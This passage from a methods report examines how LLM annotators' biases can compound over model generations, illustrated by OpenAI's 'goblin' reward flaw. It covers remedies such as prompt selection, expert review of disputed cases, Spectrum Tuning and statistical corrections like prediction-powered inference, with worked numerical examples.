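The evidence that bias grows over repeated rounds of labelling comes from experiments. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that biases also already compound across generations of released models. It cites studies in which newer models were more biased than older ones, and describes a loop in which people adopt a model's biases and pass them into later training data. But newer models also differ in size, data and training method, so comparing releases can't isolate the effect of a loop. The paper calls on developers to keep older models available and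 disclose their data sources, which would make the claim easier to test.

Developers have taken this risk seriously for some time. Taori and Hashimoto cite Google researchers who began watermarking their translation system's output so they could avoid training on it.

The best-documented case of such growth in a deployed system is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Mentions of "goblin" in its answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses used the word nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can reinforce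 a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training examples or preference data.

The case shows that a small flaw in a reward can spread through a real training process and persist into a later model, but it doesn't show a model annotator's bias growing as its successors relabel data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality.

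## How can the bias be reduced or corrected?

Some remedies change the labels, through a better prompt or a differently trained annotator. Others correct only the totals that researchers calculate from the labels. Most remedies need some labels from people, though often only a few hundred.

### Testing the definition first

Because a model's labels depend on the definition in the prompt, a team can write several definitions, test each on comments that people have already labelled, and keep the one that best matches the human labels. On one dataset, Casanova and colleagues found a gap of about 17 points in accuracy between the best and worst definitions. Two hundred human-labelled comments would be enough to detect a gap that large, but finding the better of two definitions that differ by only two points could take more than a thousand. The team should then measure accuracy on new human-labelled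 comments, because the best score among several prompts is partly due to luck.

A better definition has a limited effect, since most of the models' initial errors remained even with the correct one. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for about 0.1% of the variation they could explain in whether research conclusions were wrong, compared with 21% for the task. This probably understates the value of a good prompt, because their analysis held accuracy constant and a good prompt mainly raises accuracy.

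Researchers who try many prompts can also choose the one that gives the result they want. With 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

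### Asking for a distribution

Models can often describe how people's judgments are split even when they can't reproduce that split through repeated sampling. A developer can therefore ask a model what percentage of readers would call a joke offensive, instead of asking whether the joke is offensive. This takes one model call and no human labels, and it keeps some of the disagreement that a single yes-or-no label removes.

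The model's stated percentages can still be far off, as Ni and colleagues found on items people disagree about. A developer who has many human labels for each of a few hundred items can check for this. The developer can also use the percentages as the model's predictions in the statistical corrections described below.

### Sending experts to the disputed cases

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to find weak points in a codebook, the written guide that defines each label. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 labels for what mathematics tutors do, such as giving a hint. The researchers had six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply the earliest version of this codebook to 6,595 tutor messages.

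They scored the disagreement on each message as the entropy of the six votes divided by its maximum, log 6. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. A three-three split scores 0.39, while a split of four, one and one scores 0.48, because the score depends on the number of competing labels as well as how evenly the votes divide.

The experts then gave three kinds of feedback on the disputed cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook. The table shows how accurately the six models together labelled 4,032 other messages with each version.

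| Revision of the early codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A model revises it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label disputed messages and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own six-month revision | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

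The 300 hours include the wider annotation project, so they are not directly comparable with the three hours of feedback. The two experts also gave that feedback after finishing their six months of work, when they knew the data well and had written the labels used in the test. A team without this experience might gain less.

Most of the improvement came on the labels where the models had disagreed most. The F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57 for the ten labels with the most disagreement, and from 0.66 to 0.73 for the ten with the least. However, if all six models make the same mistake on a message, the message scores 0 for disagreement and never reaches an expert. Experts could find some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of messages on which the models agree.

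Revising the codebook without expert input lowered accuracy. In an earlier test on 586 messages, He and colleagues tried three automatic revision methods that used only the models' own labels. The revised codebooks gave 48.7% to 51.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the original.

### Why similar models add little

Disagreement is useful only if the models differ. He et al. had four models label 825 messages, both with no assigned role and in the role of each expert. Agreement was higher for the same model in different roles (a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90) than for different models in the same role (0.48 to 0.64), so changing the model produced more variety than changing the role.

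Debate between copies of a model did not replace the experts either. Two copies of GPT-4o debated 336 messages on which the experts had initially disagreed. Each copy started with one expert's label, and they argued for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual decision 52% of the time, or 48% when each copy also played the role of the expert whose label it started with.

The error formula from the start of the report shows how little a similar model contributes. If n annotators' errors have a correlation of γ, the random part of their average error is γV + (1 − γ)V/n. Setting this equal to V/m gives the number of independent annotators, m, that would do as well:

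m = n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 for résumé ratings. At that correlation, ten models are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 1/0.65, or about 1.54. If the correlation were 0.3, ten models would be worth 2.7 independent ones. The developer pays for all ten in both cases. Adding models also does not reduce a bias that they all share.

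### Training for a spread of answers

A developer who can train the annotator may be able to avoid the narrowing that usually comes with instruction tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects over 90 tasks that have many valid answers, including opinion surveys, individual people's ratings and random draws. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order, such as one person's replies to different survey questions. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers.

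The model has little information when it predicts the first answer, so it minimises its loss by giving each possible answer a probability that matches its frequency in the data. It learns from the later answers to adjust to a particular person or source. Training on the data only once makes the model less likely to memorise individual answers.

Sorensen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B with Spectrum Tuning and compared them with the developers' own base and instruction-tuned versions. They used seven datasets not used in training, most of them about how people's answers are distributed. They measured the results with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and then takes the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from each to that average. It is zero for identical distributions and, unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, never infinite. The average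 divergence was 0.069 for Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in one.

The Spectrum-tuned models improve only slightly on the base models, but base models make poor annotators because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers. The Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% of theirs on valid answers and keep most of the base models' spread.

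When the researchers trained on tasks with one right answer, in the same format, the divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equal number of examples from the varied tasks. The variety in the data therefore mattered as well as the format. Starting from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models again gave a divergence of 0.069, so ordinary tuning had apparently not destroyed the models' ability to match a distribution, at least at this size.

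Spectrum tuning requires access to a model's weights, which rules out many commercial models. The Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on tests of general ability. They also often ignored precise instructions, such as a request to answer in five words, so they could have trouble following a long codebook. And a model can match the public's spread of answers perfectly while still applying the wrong definition.

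### Correcting an average with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects an average without changing any labels. Let Y be the human label for a post, with 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful, and let f be the model's label. Writing E for an average over all posts,

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The model can label the whole collection cheaply, which gives a precise estimate of E[f], the average model label. People and the model both label a small random sample, which gives an estimate of E[Y − f], the average of the human label minus the model label.

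Suppose the model flags 3.0% of 10,000 posts. People label another 500 posts, drawn at random from the same source, and flag 9.2% of them, while the model flags 2.8% of the same 500. The corrected estimate is

3.0% + (9.2% − 2.8%) = 9.4%

With n posts in the human sample and N in the large collection, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √[Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N]

The first variance depends on how often people and the model disagree about individual posts. People flagged 46 of the 500 posts as hateful and the model flagged 14. If 10 posts are in both groups, the model missed 36 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4 others. Y − f is then 1 for 36 posts, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 460, and its variance is 40/500 − 0.064², or about 0.076. The resulting interval is 9.4%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points.

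The human labels alone would have given 9.2%, plus or minus 2.5 points. The correction removes the model's bias, but the 10,000 model labels add almost no precision because this model misses most hateful posts. A model that missed only 6 of the 46 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4 others would reduce the margin of error to 1.4 points. Matching that without a model would take about 1,700 human labels.

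A very poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, on the model's labels:

λ × (model's average over the collection) + average of (Y − λf) over the sample

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ because the model's expected average is added once and subtracted once. At λ = 0, the model's labels have no effect on the estimate. Setting the derivative of the variance to zero gives the best value, Cov(f, Y)/[(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]. In the example, this is about 0.6, and the result is as precise as 573 human labels would be, which saves the team 73 labels. The same calculation can correct a model judge's average marks, but Dorner and colleagues' limit on the saving applies there.

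The human sample must be random. If moderators label only the posts that users report, the difference they find may not hold for the other posts. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals were too narrow when the data used to train a model were reused to correct its predictions. A team that uses the same 500 posts to choose its prompt and to make the correction runs a similar risk. Song and colleagues also found that when the chance of a label being missing depends on the label itself, every method they tried was biased, including using human labels alone.

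The method also takes the human labels as correct, so any bias in them enters the estimate in full.

Finally, the method corrects the estimate but not the individual labels. The team in the example knows that about 9.4% of posts are hateful, but doesn't know which ones. Only 3.0% of posts are labelled hateful in its dataset, and a classifier trained on it would learn to miss the hateful posts that were mislabelled. To improve the training labels, the team would have to find and relabel the wrong ones, as in Lu and Smith's experiments with student classifiers.

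### Choosing which texts people label

Researchers often want to know how a label relates to something else, such as whether one party's supporters post more hate speech. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. It replaces each text's label with a value

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the expert's label from the model's label and other information about the text. R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the researchers selected it for the expert. To avoid overfitting, they make each prediction with a program trained on other texts.

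If experts label 500 of 10,000 texts at random, each text's chance of being labeled, π, is 0.05. Suppose a text has a predicted value g of 0.03. If an expert reads it (R = 1) and calls it hateful (Y = 1), its corrected value is 0.03 + (1 − 0.03)/0.05, or 19.43. If no expert reads it (R = 0), its value stays at 0.03. Neither number makes sense as a label for one text, but R/π averages 1 over repeated random selections, so g cancels out and the average value is Y. Researchers can then use the values in an ordinary regression.

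When every text has the same chance of selection and g is the model's label, the average of these values equals the prediction-powered estimate. The design-based version also works when the chances differ. For example, a team studying rare hate speech can send experts half of the flagged posts and 2% of the others, as long as it records each post's chance of selection and none is zero.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method corrected the intervals' coverage. In tests on 18 datasets, it kept bias low, and its overall errors were similar to those of methods that don't guarantee low bias. It can't correct results for a new population of texts if experts had no chance to sample from it.

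### Separate estimates for different groups

Both corrections assume that each text has one right label. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) instead estimate a separate average for each group of people. Their method starts with a random sample, uses it to find which groups' answers the model predicts worst, and then collects more human labels from those groups. It weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

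The researchers took 1,000 ratings of offensiveness and 1,000 of politeness, and allowed each method about 200 human labels per task. The table shows results for three age groups, with errors in percentage points.

| Method | Offensiveness: intervals containing the true mean | Offensiveness: average error | Offensiveness: error for ages 50+ | Politeness: average error | Politeness: error for ages 50+ |
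|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 53% | 14.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 in the role of the group | 13% | 19.7 | 28.4 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Correction with a random sample | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Correction with a targeted sample | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

Correction made a large difference for offensiveness and a small one for politeness. Targeting reduced the error for people over 50 but raised the average error on both tasks, because giving that group more labels left fewer for the others. The politeness result for people over 50 is based on only about 12 labels with targeting and 9 without. Mehrotra and colleagues present targeting as a way to help the groups that models represent worst and do not claim it is better overall.

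Asking GPT-5.2 to play a member of the group did not reliably correct the bias. When it rated offensiveness as a person aged 35 to 49, none of the resulting intervals contained the true mean for that age group. Even an accurate group average can hide disagreement within the group.

### What corrections trade away

Baumann and colleagues tested hypotheses that each compared two sets of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and treated the result from the full set of human labels as correct. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall rate of wrong conclusions, 31%, gives equal weight to the two situations. Even when GPT-4o's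 labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was off by about 40% on average.

The team then tested 21 ways of using a human-labeled sample. Replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever they existed still left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced the rate substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that sends people the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

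Both methods missed many more real effects than the uncorrected mixture of labels did, and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points. Uncorrected model labels give a narrow confidence interval that may be centered on the wrong value. The correction shifts the interval and widens it to reflect the small human sample, so many real differences are no longer statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues suggest using corrected estimates or human labels alone for claims of a new discovery, and using the uncorrected mixture only when missing an effect would be worse than reporting one that doesn't exist.

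With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used model labels. This seems to conflict with *PPI++*, whose tests and theory indicate that a well-chosen λ is essentially never worse than the human sample alone. But these tests covered different corrections from the one in *PPI++*. Those corrections have to learn their predictions or weights from the same small human sample, which could lose more precision than weak model labels add.

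The study also left out texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so it can't show how well the corrections work on such texts. It tested models only up to GPT-4o, and newer ones may make fewer errors. More accurate labels would narrow the corrected intervals, as in the hate-speech example, and so reduce the number of missed effects.

### When reviewers see the model's answer

A common safeguard is to have people review the model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd-workers. In the main experiment, the workers used a codebook of 20 themes to label 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text or as existing highlights.

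When workers saw the labels GPT-4 suggested, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the labels appeared, compared with 40% when workers saw no suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. With text suggestions, the majority also found 19 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 4 without suggestions.

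Testing the models against the reviewed labels made them look much better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Checking against a second model would not have exposed the problem, because Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of the unaided workers.

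Some of the suggestions may have been right. The task was subjective, the unaided workers often disagreed, and the study had no independent answer key. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowd-workers do. But workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They also felt more confident, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal the suggestions' influence.

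It is safer for people to label before they see the model's answer. In He and colleagues' study, experts labelled disputed messages without seeing the models' predictions, and their feedback improved the codebook far more than editing a model's draft did. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Keeping model output out of the human sample can be difficult. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reported that contractors who helped to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do their work. Thousands of contractors assessed users' prompts and chatbot responses, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. OpenAI's internal rules barred them from using ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business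 Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

Copied labels would also undermine the statistical corrections. Suppose that half of the 500 "human" labels in the hate-speech example came from the model. The sample would show about 30 hateful posts instead of 46, and the corrected estimate would be 6.2% instead of 9.4%. The margin of error would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.8 because the "human" labels would agree with the model's more often. The team's estimate would look more precise, but its interval would exclude the right answer.
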